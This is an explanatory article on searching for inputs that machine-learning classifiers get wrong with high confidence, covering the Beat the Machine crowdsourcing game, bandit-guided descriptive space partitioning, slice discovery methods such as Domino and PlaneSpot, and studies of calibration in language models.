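# Searching with crowd workers and explore-exploit algorithms for the inputs a model gets confidently wrong

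## Errors a model makes with confidence, and why ordinary testing misses them

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is an input that a model gets wrong while reporting high confidence in its answer. If a spam filter passes a fraudulent message with a confidence of 0.51, its operator could have anticipated the error because the score is close to a toss-up. If the confidence is 0.99, the operator gets no warning, because the score doesn't distinguish the message from the thousands that the filter classified correctly.

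Researchers have looked for such errors since the early 2010s, mostly with human help. Some pay crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small sums, to find inputs that a model gets wrong. Others let an algorithm choose which inputs to check and use people only to supply the right answers. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost on paying workers to find these errors, calls them "unknown unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, about "things we don't know we don't know".

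### The terms of the search

Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a web page, and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) formally stated the problem of searching for confident errors, and later work has built on that formulation. The paper treats the classifier as a black box, meaning that the searcher can see the label and score for any input but has no access to the model's workings or its training data. A court that buys a tool for predicting reoffending is often in this position.

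The searcher first sets a confidence threshold. Errors above it count as unknown unknowns, and errors below it as known unknowns. Lakkaraju and colleagues used 0.65 in their experiments, which is a low threshold, since a score of 0.65 taken at face value means a 35% chance of error.

The searcher also names a critical class, the label that is most harmful when wrongly assigned. For example, a company that screens web pages to keep its clients' advertisements off hateful ones is harmed most when the classifier labels a hateful page "benign". The critical class is "benign", even though the system exists to catch hateful pages. The search then covers every input that the classifier has given the critical label with confidence above the threshold.

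To find out which of these inputs are errors, the searcher asks an oracle for their true labels. The oracle can be crowd workers or experts, but in most experiments it is a set of labels already stored with the data. Each query takes time or money, so the searcher has a budget. Here *c* is the critical class, *o(x)* is the oracle's label for input *x*, and *B* is the number of queries the budget allows. In its simplest form, the task is to choose *B* inputs so that *o(x)* differs from *c* for as many of them as possible.

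Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate the problem with cats and dogs. Suppose that all the dogs in the training photographs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Color alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the model may learn to use color and ignore other features, such as nose shape, whiskers and eye shape. Given a white dog, it then returns "cat" with high confidence, because the score measures how clearly the animal fits the learned rule, not whether the rule is right.

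Any crowd worker would label the photograph correctly, but the model will make the same error on nearly every photograph of a white dog. These photographs form a blind spot, a region of similar inputs on which the model is repeatedly wrong and confident.

### Where blind spots come from

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their method on errors with three origins. The first is biased training data. They took 10,000 sentences from film reviews and removed sub-groups of the negative ones from the training half, so that it lacked certain ways of expressing dislike. The second is a shift between training and use. They trained a model on Amazon reviews of electronics and then applied it to reviews of books, where a word like "unpredictable" may be praise rather than a complaint. The third is the absence of a whole recognizable kind of input from the training data. To test this, they recreated the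 cat-and-dog example with 25,000 photographs, keeping only black dogs and non-black cats for training.

These causes overlap. The absence of white dogs, for example, is also a bias in the data. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) adds two more causes: a classifier too simple to express the true distinction, and aspects of the world that its designers never modeled. The last is probably the hardest to study. Experimenters who create a blind spot by removing the white dogs already know what there is to find, and that blind spot may be tidier than one that arises by accident.

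### Random sampling

The ordinary way to test a classifier is to draw a random sample of its outputs, have people label them and count the errors. Attenberg and colleagues show with the hate-speech filter how badly this works for rare and serious errors. Suppose that 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech (they put the true figure lower) and that the classifier errs on 5% of the pages in each class. (Their text has "95% error rate", a slip for 95% accuracy; their results follow only from the latter.) The share of all pages that are both hateful and missed is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. A random sample of that size contains, on average:

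| | Hateful pages | Benign pages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 19 | 18,981 |
| Wrong label | 1 | 999 |
| Total | 20 | 19,980 |

The inspectors read 20,000 pages and find about 1,000 false alarms and one hateful page that the classifier missed. Skipping every page that the classifier flagged as hateful removes the false alarms but hardly shortens the work, since 18,982 pages remain. Reliable labeling often takes more than one person per page, as Attenberg and colleagues point out. With three people per page, finding the single error takes nearly 57,000 judgments. That error may also be a known unknown, a page that the classifier passed with a confidence barely above one half.

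Unusual kinds of hate speech, such as the hatred of dwarves that Attenberg and colleagues encountered in practice, are rarer still. If one such kind made up one in a hundred hateful pages, a random sample would contain one example per 100,000 pages. If the classifier missed every one, the share of hateful pages it caught would fall by only about one percentage point.

Even an error rate of one page in 20,000 means that a system filtering a billion pages passes 50,000 hateful ones. These errors also tend to stay hidden. A cardholder will eventually report a fraudulent charge, but people may never notice a hateful page that a filter has passed.

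### Uncertainty sampling

Random inspection wastes effort on correct answers, so an obvious remedy is to inspect the answers most likely to be wrong. Active learning, the branch of machine learning that chooses which examples people should label, usually does this by uncertainty sampling, which sends people the inputs the model is least confident about. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes the practice with a photograph that may show a cat. A person checks the photograph only if the model is uncertain about it.

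Uncertainty sampling finds plenty of errors, because confidence generally goes with accuracy, but these errors are known unknowns. Suppose a searcher has 10,000 photographs and a budget of 500 queries. The model scores 1,000 of the photographs below 0.7, and it labels 200 white dogs as cats with scores above 0.95. Uncertainty sampling spends all 500 queries on the low-scoring photographs and reaches none of the dogs. Attenberg and colleagues think that several more elaborate strategies, such as choosing inputs on which a committee of models disagrees, have the same defect, and write that such methods "look exactly where we don't want to look". They observe that a tester who cared only about the number of errors would do best to sample only the low-confidence region, and would then find no unknown unknowns.

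The method still works poorly when restricted to confident answers, because among those answers a slightly lower score is a poor guide to where the errors are. Lakkaraju and colleagues ranked the inputs above their threshold from least to most confident and spent the whole budget, a fifth of the set, on the inputs at the top of that list. On the cat-and-dog photographs, this scored lower on errors found minus labeling costs than their own method, which uses each answer from the oracle to decide where to look next.

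### Finding, improving and estimating

Both sampling methods are sound for other purposes. The random sample of 20,000 pages contains 1,000 errors, so it gives an excellent estimate of the classifier's overall error rate, 5%. It just doesn't work for finding the dangerous errors. Uncertainty sampling is a good way to improve a model, because labels for borderline cases help to place the boundary between classes. Bansal and Weld aim to understand the limits of a classifier that someone else supplies, and they recommend active learning to readers who want better performance instead.

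Finding a model's confident errors is a separate task from improving the model or estimating its error rate, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the others. Attenberg and colleagues warn that training a model on too many of its worst mistakes can ruin it, much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest of the data, although some training methods benefit greatly from giving errors extra weight. A search also does not directly yield an error rate. If searchers look where they expect failures and the model gets a quarter of the inputs they collect wrong, it may still fail on far fewer than a quarter of ordinary inputs. A later section covers what such a search can measure.

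### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, so a model that reports 0.95 and is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 0.15. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors. Of 1,000 answers at 0.95, about 50 will be wrong, and some critics of the search for unknown unknowns object that such errors are to be expected. But calibration is an average over many inputs, so it would be the same whether those 50 errors were scattered among unrelated photographs or were all on photographs of white dogs.

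### Confidence in a language model

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and its confidence can mean several things. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence it states in the text ("I am 80% sure"), and behavior such as hedging or refusing. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also measures agreement by asking a model the same question ten times.

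The choice of prompt can decide which errors count as unknown unknowns. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, so the average would pass a confidence threshold of 0.65 only with the original prompt.

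Stated confidence is easier to obtain, but its quality varies widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse than that. The questions were meant to be tricky, and a quarter of them were unknowable without having been there, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. But it shows that a stated percentage needs checking before anyone sets a threshold on it.

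Training can improve confidence scores without removing the blind spots. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But on questions far from the training material, the trained score mostly tracked how consistently the model chose one option, so a model that picks the same wrong option every time receives a high score, as in the white dog example.

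In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) tested whether confidence alone could identify the subjects that most need attention. The test used 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subject areas and one small model, gpt-4.1-mini. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, 21% of the model's answers were confident and wrong. Okutomi then looked for a score that would predict in which areas the model benefited most from a prompt to check its own answer, with permission to abstain. Two measures based only on confidence had almost no correlation with the benefit (rank correlations of −0.07 and −0.04), while the error rate had a correlation of 0.85. These figures are rough because there were only 11 areas, and the error rate, unlike the confidence measures, can only be computed by someone who knows the right answers.

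## Paying people to find inputs that defeat a model

People who can recognize a model's errors can also search for them. In *Beat the Machine*, which Attenberg and colleagues presented at a workshop in San Francisco in August 2011, crowd workers searched the web for pages that a classifier would get wrong. They earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The paper compares the workers to "white hat" hackers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, although the workers had no special training.

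The project grew out of online advertising. In a talk the same year, *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) described a drug company that could not advertise on pages about swine flu and an airline that wanted its ads kept away from reports of crashes. Clients like these needed a classifier within days, too soon for a company's own staff to collect and label training pages.

The researchers first paid workers to find examples of a category rather than label pages chosen for them. This approach suits rare content. Attenberg and Provost (2009) had studied how best to use human effort for such content, including hate speech and pornography, in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*. But the workers had no incentive to find anything new. After a while, the pages they found resembled those already collected, and the classifier stopped improving.

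The researchers used cross-validation, a standard test that repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. It did not reveal the problem because both parts came from the same narrow collection, which contained only the kinds of pages the workers had thought of. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis called this the assumption of a "closed world", in which the available data represent every input the model will receive. An algorithm that picks pages from a stored collection has the same limitation, but a person can bring in a page from outside.

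### Four versions of the game

In the first version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong. The work paid 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error. Trained freelancers judged the pages in the automated system, and student interns judged them in the experiments, so that workers could not confirm their own claims.

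Nearly all the money was in the bonus. Ipeirotis wrote in a 2011 blog post, *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?*, that effective wages of $1 an hour or less were not uncommon on Mechanical Turk. At $1 an hour, a full bonus was worth half an hour's work. A player would have had to submit 500 addresses to earn $1 from the base payment alone.

The first version failed because players had to wait a few minutes to a few hours for the judges. In the meantime they couldn't tell whether they were playing well, so they had little chance to learn what worked.

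The second version classified each address immediately, showed the player the result and asked whether it was correct. A player who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once a judge confirmed the error. This removed much of the delay but created two new problems.

One problem was that players went after the wrong errors. The researchers wanted hateful pages that the classifier had passed as benign, but false alarms were much easier to find because a player only had to look through flagged pages and pick out the harmless ones. The random sample of 20,000 pages described earlier contained 999 false alarms and one missed hateful page. If both kinds of error pay the same, hardly anyone will look for missed hateful pages.

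The other problem was cheating. Some players submitted random addresses and always claimed that the classifier was wrong. This can pay even when the judges are good. If judges wrongly upheld one false claim in a hundred, a 50-cent bonus would earn a cheater half a cent per address on average, more than double the base payment of a fifth of a cent.

The third version split the game into two tasks. In one, players looked for offensive pages that the classifier passed as benign. In the other, they looked for benign pages that it flagged as offensive. In the first task, the system could now reject any page that the classifier clearly recognized as hateful. Previously, a player could mark such a page "not hate speech" and hope a judge would agree. Players could still submit an ordinary benign page and claim it was hateful, so the system still depended on its judges.

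The fourth version tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so the largest payments went to unknown unknowns. An error at close to 100% confidence earned 1,000 points, worth the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. Players also got a small bonus for borderline pages that the classifier labeled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated only 60% likely to be hateful.

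### Results against stratified sampling

Attenberg and colleagues tested this last version on two classifiers, one for adult content and one for hate speech. They compared the players' results with a stratified random sample, which they drew by dividing the range of scores from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and taking the same number of pages from each. Few pages have middling scores, so this method over-samples the pages on which the classifier is unsure and usually finds far more errors than a plain random sample.

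For adult content, inspectors found errors in 16% of the sampled pages, while more than 25% of the players' submissions were errors. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. Ipeirotis said in his talk that players found errors at 10 to 100 times the base rate. If he was referring to similar success rates, the classifiers were wrong on roughly 0.3% to 3% of ordinary pages.

The severity of the errors matters more here than their number. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page benign with 100% confidence. If that share was the same for both classifiers, about seven in every 100 hate-speech submissions were errors of this kind. Most of the errors in the stratified sample were close to the boundary between the two classes.

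### The attempts that nobody counted

The 27% for players and the 9% for sampling have different denominators. The 9% counts every page that an inspector read. Players saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could drop the pages it got right. Suppose a player tries 200 pages, drops 150 and submits 50, and the judges confirm 13 errors. That is 26% of the pages submitted but only 6.5% of the pages tried, which is lower than the 9% for sampling.

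Attenberg and colleagues do not report how many pages players tried or how long they spent. The system classified each address when a player entered it, so a log could have recorded the number of pages. Without that count, the claim that players find errors more efficiently holds only for the judges' time.

The players' low success rate is also a little surprising. Someone who can see the classifier's answer and read the page should usually know whether the answer is wrong, yet about three-quarters of the submissions were not errors. Some players were probably after the small bonus for uncertain answers, and others may still have been cheating. The base payment also rewarded players for submitting anything. The success rate may therefore depend as much on the players' honesty as on their skill.

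Some players may have disagreed with the judges. The paper assumes, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute the true label of a page once they knew it. But Ipeirotis's talk includes ratings by the chief executive of AdSafe, the advertising-safety company that supplied the project's data. The executive was stricter than the talk's reference labels, rating 80% of general-audience sites as needing parental guidance and all parental-guidance sites as restricted. A player with those standards would report many errors that a more lenient judge would reject.

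Still, the stratified sample is a weak baseline for finding confident errors, because much of its success came from pages the classifier was unsure about. A random sample of the classifier's confident answers would be a fairer comparison. Attenberg and colleagues think that with a capable model, such a sample might need millions of pages to contain one error.

Players would probably find errors at a higher rate than random sampling does, even if they made many unrecorded attempts. If they had tried 100 pages for each one they submitted, seven confident errors per 100 submissions would be seven per 10,000 pages tried, compared with one missed hateful page per 20,000 in the plain random sample described earlier.

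Ipeirotis put the cost of a student intern at $15 an hour for 200 websites, or 7.5 cents per site. At that price, finding one hate-speech error by stratified sampling takes about 11 inspections and costs 83 cents. Finding one through the game takes about four submissions and costs roughly 80 cents if the error earns the full bonus. By the same calculation, an adult-content error costs 47 cents to find by sampling and about 80 cents through the game.

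So the game was not clearly cheaper for finding errors of any kind. But if a quarter of the errors found through the game are confident ones, each confident error costs about $3 to find, while finding a single missed hateful page by inspecting 20,000 random pages costs $1,500.

### Isolated oddities or coherent regions

Attenberg and colleagues also asked whether the players had found isolated errors or whole regions where the classifier fails. They trained a new model to distinguish the two kinds of error found in the game, offensive pages that the classifier had passed and benign pages that it had flagged, and tested it by cross-validation. If the errors were all isolated, training on some of them would not help the model with the others.

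The new model did well, and Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the game finds systematic errors. A model trained in the same way on pages from the stratified sample did less well, which they attribute to the ambiguity of borderline pages. Each model did poorly on the errors found by the other method. They take this to mean that players had reached parts of the input space that sampling had missed.

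The first result may have a less interesting explanation. The original classifier was wrong about every page in the players' set, so anyone could separate the hateful pages from the benign ones perfectly by reversing its answers. Suppose the classifier relies on slurs, so it flags a history article that quotes them and misses a hateful page written in code words. A new model trained on errors like these can learn that pages with slurs are benign and pages without them are hateful. It would then do well on the errors held back for testing but be useless on the rest of the web.

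A reversed rule should also be easier to learn from confident errors than from borderline ones, because the evidence that misled the classifier is stronger. That would explain the difference in quality that the experiment found. The poor transfer between the two sets is some evidence against this explanation, since a reversed classifier should work on both, though it would be least reliable on borderline pages. A better test would mix the hateful pages that the classifier missed with ordinary benign pages, and check whether a model trained on some of the missed pages could identify the others.

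Ipeirotis's talk offers more direct evidence that coherent regions exist. Once players found a hole in the classifier, they kept probing it. His example, multilingual pornography, looks like a genuine blind spot.

However, this habit also makes the learning experiment harder to interpret. Players who keep returning to one blind spot will submit similar pages even if most of the classifier's errors are scattered. Cross-validation then puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, which raises the score. The evidence that players found some blind spots is still fairly good, but it can't show what share of the classifier's errors lie in them.

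Ipeirotis said that the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without making it worse. The classifier may have learned partly reversed rules from them, such as that slurs indicate a harmless page, or the training set may have ended up with too many extreme cases.

### What the bonus pays for

The bonus in the 2011 experiments depended on whether a judge confirmed the error and how confident the classifier had been, but not on whether the error was new. The hundredth pornographic page in the same foreign language paid as much as the first and took much less effort to find, so players who wanted to earn money had good reason to keep submitting such pages. The same problem had ended the earlier collection of training pages, though with repeated examples instead of repeated errors.

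Ipeirotis proposed three levels of reward to deal with this. A confident error that the researchers could not have predicted from earlier discoveries earned the highest reward, a predictable one earned a medium reward, and a page on which the classifier was already unsure earned a low one. The scheme needs a way to predict errors from those already found, which is possible only if the errors follow patterns. As the predictions improve, the pay for familiar kinds of error falls, and workers have a reason to look for other kinds.

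A longer version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Data and Information Quality* in 2015. Provost (2017), in *So You've Built a Machine Learning Model… Now What?*, summarizes its incentive as $1 for beating the machine and a tenth of a cent "if the machine already knows", a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In the 2011 version, the full bonus was only 250 times the base payment for an address.

Provost also draws on the journal version to explain why a model has such holes. Besides gaps in the training data, he lists biased labeling and the tendency of learning methods to favor larger subpopulations. This tendency makes variety especially important, because a small group can be missing from the model's rules even when the training data include it, and players who keep working on one large hole will not find it.

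Higher pay for new errors still leaves players to decide where to look. Some later methods give them more direction. One asks people to describe patterns of error instead of submitting single pages. Another, *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), combines crowdsourcing with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards.

The bonus also did not depend on how common an error was. A page that was the only one of its kind and a page that resembled 100,000 others would both earn 50 cents if the classifier was equally confident about them. Ipeirotis planned to use each discovered page as a search query, estimate from the results how many similar pages the web contained, and pay more for the common ones. This would tie payments more closely to real-world frequency, which the share of successful submissions does not measure.

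The harm an error does matters as well as how often it occurs. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a single page can badly damage a company's public image if the company's advertising turns out to support it. Neither the original bonus nor the planned one distinguished between a mildly offensive page and a violent one. The classifier's confidence is a poor measure of harm because it describes the model, not the consequences of the error. It can also fail to separate one error from another, since a classifier that reports nearly 100% confidence in almost everything will earn workers the full bonus for almost every error they find.

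These gaps grow when people invent cases instead of finding them. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that he was working on a system to detect misconduct in financial institutions. Its data already included past cases, so independent financial analysts were to invent ones that nobody had caught or would anticipate. Unlike a web page that a player submits, which exists and which a judge can read, an invented fraud may never happen, and only another expert's opinion can establish whether it is plausible.

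## Dividing the inputs into groups that may fail together

Players who found an error in the 2011 classifier kept trying similar inputs, because one error suggested there were others like it. An algorithm can do the same if it can measure how similar inputs are. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore start by grouping the inputs a classifier is confident about, before anyone checks the labels. A bandit algorithm then chooses which group to sample next.

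The approach assumes that confident errors caused by biased training data cluster in certain parts of the input space, and that the searcher's features can describe those parts. If the data recorded only each animal's color, white dogs would look the same as white cats, and finding one misclassified dog would hardly help to find the next. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that without informative features, no algorithm can do better than blind search.

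### Descriptive space partitioning

Their grouping method, descriptive space partitioning, builds groups from short rules. A standard data-mining algorithm first finds combinations of feature values that often occur together. Each combination becomes a candidate pattern, such as "white and long-snouted", and covers every input that fits it. Most inputs fit several patterns, so the method has to choose a set that covers everything without putting unlike inputs together. It computes five quantities for each pattern:

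- *g*₁: the distance of the covered inputs' features from their own average, added up over the inputs
- *g*₂: the distance of those features from the averages of all the other candidate patterns, added up over inputs and patterns
- *g*₃: the distance of the covered inputs' confidence scores from their own average
- *g*₄: the distance of those scores from the average scores of all the other patterns
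- *g*₅: the number of conditions in the pattern

The penalty for a pattern is λ₁*g*₁ − λ₂*g*₂ + λ₃*g*₃ − λ₄*g*₄ + λ₅*g*₅, where the λs set the importance of each quantity. A pattern has a low penalty if it covers inputs that resemble one another, differ from the rest and fit a short description. The formula includes confidence because a classifier that gives two similar inputs the same label with similar confidence has probably handled them the same way.

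The task is then to find the set of patterns with the lowest total weight that covers every input. This is a weighted set cover problem, and no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use a greedy rule, repeatedly choosing the pattern that covers the most still-uncovered inputs per unit of weight until every input has a group. An input that fits several of the chosen patterns goes to the one with the nearest average.

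For weighted set cover in general, the greedy rule finds a cover whose total weight is at most about ln *N* times the minimum, where *N* is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that factor is about seven. This guarantee does not limit how many errors the search will miss.

### A small example

Suppose a classifier that relies on color has labeled six photographs "cat". Two show white dogs with long snouts (confidence 0.95), two show white cats with short snouts (0.95), and two show brown cats with short snouts (0.85). The searcher has two features, color (white = 1, brown = 0) and snout (long = 1, short = 0), and measures distance by adding the differences in the two. There are three candidate patterns. Let λ₁, λ₃ and λ₅ be 1, and let λ₂ and λ₄ be 0.1.

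| Pattern | Photos covered | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | *g*₃ | *g*₄ | *g*₅ | Cost | Photos per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.68 |
| Long snout | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.59 | 3.39 |
| Short snout | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.16 | 1.85 |

The greedy rule takes "long snout" first. "Short snout" covers all four remaining photographs, at 1.85 per unit of cost, while "white" covers only two, at 0.84, so the rule takes "short snout" and stops. Both errors, the white dogs, are now in one group, so a query that exposes one points to the other.

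This procedure can fail when the subtracted terms make a cost negative. If λ₂ rises to 0.3, the costs become 1.18 for "white", 0.16 for "short snout" and −0.21 for "long snout". "Long snout" now has the lowest cost, but dividing by a negative cost ranks it last. The rule therefore picks "short snout" and then "white", and the white cats, which lie equally near both averages, may be grouped with the dogs.

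The ln *N* guarantee also requires positive costs. The terms *g*₂ and *g*₄, which lower the cost, add up distances to every other candidate, so they grow with the number of candidates, which may be in the thousands in a real dataset. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not say how they keep the costs positive. They set the λs by minimizing the total cost on 5% of the test inputs that the classifier gave the critical label. But raising λ₂ or λ₄ always lowers that total, so they must have limited the λs in some way that the paper doesn't report.

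### The four datasets

The experiments used the film reviews, Amazon reviews and animal photographs described earlier, along with a set of subjective and objective sentences about films. Later work on the problem has used all four datasets.

| Data | Critical class | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Positive | Training half lacks some sub-groups of negative sentences |
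| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences about films | Objective | Training half lacks some sub-groups of subjective sentences |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Training on electronics, use on books |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | Cat | Training half has only black dogs and non-black cats |

The features are the words that occur in the texts and the superpixels in the photographs. Superpixels are small patches of similar neighboring pixels, and each is recorded as present or absent.

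Bansal and Weld had to rebuild the datasets because the originals were not public, and their description shows how much choice researchers have in planting a blind spot. For both sets of film sentences, they trained a decision tree, which sorts sentences into groups by asking a series of questions about their words. They then randomly chose one final group in which most sentences were negative and deleted all its sentences from the training set. For the photographs, crowd workers rated how black each animal was from 1 to 5. Bansal and Weld removed the cats rated 5 from the training set and made "dog" the critical class. Their blind spot is therefore black cats, whereas the original paper's was white and brown dogs, so the two papers' results on the cat and dog photographs concern different errors.

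### How far the groups concentrate the errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues judged a grouping by its entropy, which measures how evenly the unknown unknowns are spread over the groups. The entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each group's share of all the unknown unknowns. It is 0 when one group holds them all and 3 when eight groups hold equal shares. Lower values are better, because a search can gain nothing from the grouping if every group has the same share.

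Descriptive space partitioning had 32–37% lower entropy than a random grouping with the same number and sizes of groups. If the random grouping had an entropy of 3 bits, equivalent to an even spread over eight groups, a 35% reduction would lower it to 1.95 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about four. That concentration is useful, but it still leaves several groups to search.

The method also had lower entropy than k-means, a common algorithm that divides inputs into *k* clusters around central points, whether k-means used features, confidence or both. K-means did much worse with only one of them than with both. The comparison with random grouping is more informative because it holds the group sizes fixed, and entropy doesn't measure group size. If one group holds all 50 errors, the entropy is 0 whether the group has 100 inputs or 5,000, but in the larger group a searcher needs about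 100 queries to find each error.

The groups themselves are perhaps the most persuasive result. In the photographs, one pattern matched white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs. The superpixels evidently held information about species that the classifier had not used, as the second assumption requires.

### When errors do not cluster

Three of the four datasets cannot really test the first assumption, because the experimenters produced the errors by removing whole sub-groups from the training data. Bansal and Weld's procedure even guarantees that each missing group of sentences has a simple description, since each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a combination of conditions on words. The patterns in descriptive space partitioning are also combinations of conditions.

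The Amazon reviews are a better test because nobody chose which book reviews the classifier would get wrong. The entropy still fell by about as much as in the other datasets. This is fairly good evidence that natural errors can cluster, though it comes from a single pair of product categories.

Grouping doesn't help find errors that are spread evenly across the groups. Suppose that 10,000 confident answers contain 200 errors. If 150 of them are in one group of 300, half the queries in that group will find an error. If the 200 are spread evenly across 100 groups of 100, every group has an error rate of 2%, and the search does no better than random sampling.

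In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined how concentrated language models' errors are, counting errors of any confidence. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the 49 educational standards that the problems test, then identified the standards on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such standards, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, the stronger model, had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

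So nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors fell under standards where it was right more than two-thirds of the time. These errors may still cluster by a property the standards don't record, such as awkward wording. But the result suggests that as models improve, broad, easily named blind spots become rarer and this kind of grouping helps find a smaller share of the errors.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of failure clusters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clustering algorithm has more failures to divide when a model makes more errors.

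### From pixels to embeddings

Whether errors cluster also depends on how the searcher represents the inputs. Bansal and Weld grouped photographs by their raw pixel values, which are a poor guide to content. Moving a dog slightly to the left in a photograph changes thousands of pixels, while photographs of a dog and a cat on the same lawn may share most of their pixels. Bansal and Weld suggest combining several representations in future work.

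Most later methods use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Their developers call the task slice discovery, where a slice is a set of inputs that share some property. These methods usually start with the true label of every input, whereas descriptive space partitioning needs no labels. They therefore help explain errors that someone has already paid to find, and they usually count errors regardless of how confident the model was.

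*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits a statistical model in which each group has a typical embedding, true label and prediction. Photographs that look alike and are misclassified in the same way, such as dogs classified as cats, tend to fall in the same group. Domino then names each group by searching a list of phrases for one whose embedding matches the group.

One test compared embeddings by the share of a group's ten most typical members that belonged to a known blind spot. On everyday photographs with simulated classifiers, the share was 57% for CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. It was 9 percentage points lower for BiT, a network trained on images alone, and 23 points lower for a network with random weights. Caption-style training also helped with chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

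With real classifiers, CLIP lost its advantage over BiT on the photographs, but both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own internal activations. This helps a searcher who has no access to those activations. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned a misleading correlation, as in the white dog example. Eyuboglu and colleagues think that a classifier relying on a correlated property is likely to represent that property internally.

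*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups inputs by the training examples that most influenced their predictions, instead of by appearance. This could group errors with a common cause even if the inputs look different, but it requires the training data, which an outside searcher often lacks.

### Tests against known blind spots

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a classifier and at least one known blind spot caused by a rare sub-group, a misleading correlation or wrong training labels. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the blind spots, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

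For the blind spots caused by correlations, Domino's grouping step did worse than sorting the inputs by true label and prediction. This makes sense for cases like the white dogs. If nearly every dog that the classifier calls a cat is white, sorting already puts those photographs in one group, and a more complex algorithm can only split the group or add other photographs to it.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) wanted tests in which they knew every blind spot. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained classifiers to say whether a square was present. To plant a blind spot, they gave wrong labels to all training pictures with a certain combination of features, such as a square together with a circle. They counted a blind spot as found if the method's groups that lay at least 80% inside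 it together covered at least 80% of it. For photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Found, simple shapes | Found, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, their own method, groups inputs by both features and confidence, as descriptive space partitioning does, but first compresses the features into two dimensions. It missed more than half of the blind spots in real photographs, even under the easier thresholds. The methods generally did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse on narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras.

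Planting a blind spot in real photographs can also fail. In 25 of 90 COCO experiments, the classifier did not learn all the intended errors, and Plumb and colleagues excluded those experiments. The classifier was less likely to learn narrow blind spots when the researchers tried to plant several at once, so the remaining 65 experiments contain a larger share of broad blind spots, which are easier to find. The classifiers may also have had natural blind spots that nobody recorded. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether errors planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones.

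### Tests with people

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied natural errors instead of planted ones. They trained a model to recognize objects in COCO photographs and used Domino and PlaneSpot to group its errors. They then showed the groups to 15 computer science students, who described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. As a baseline, the students also saw random collections of errors.

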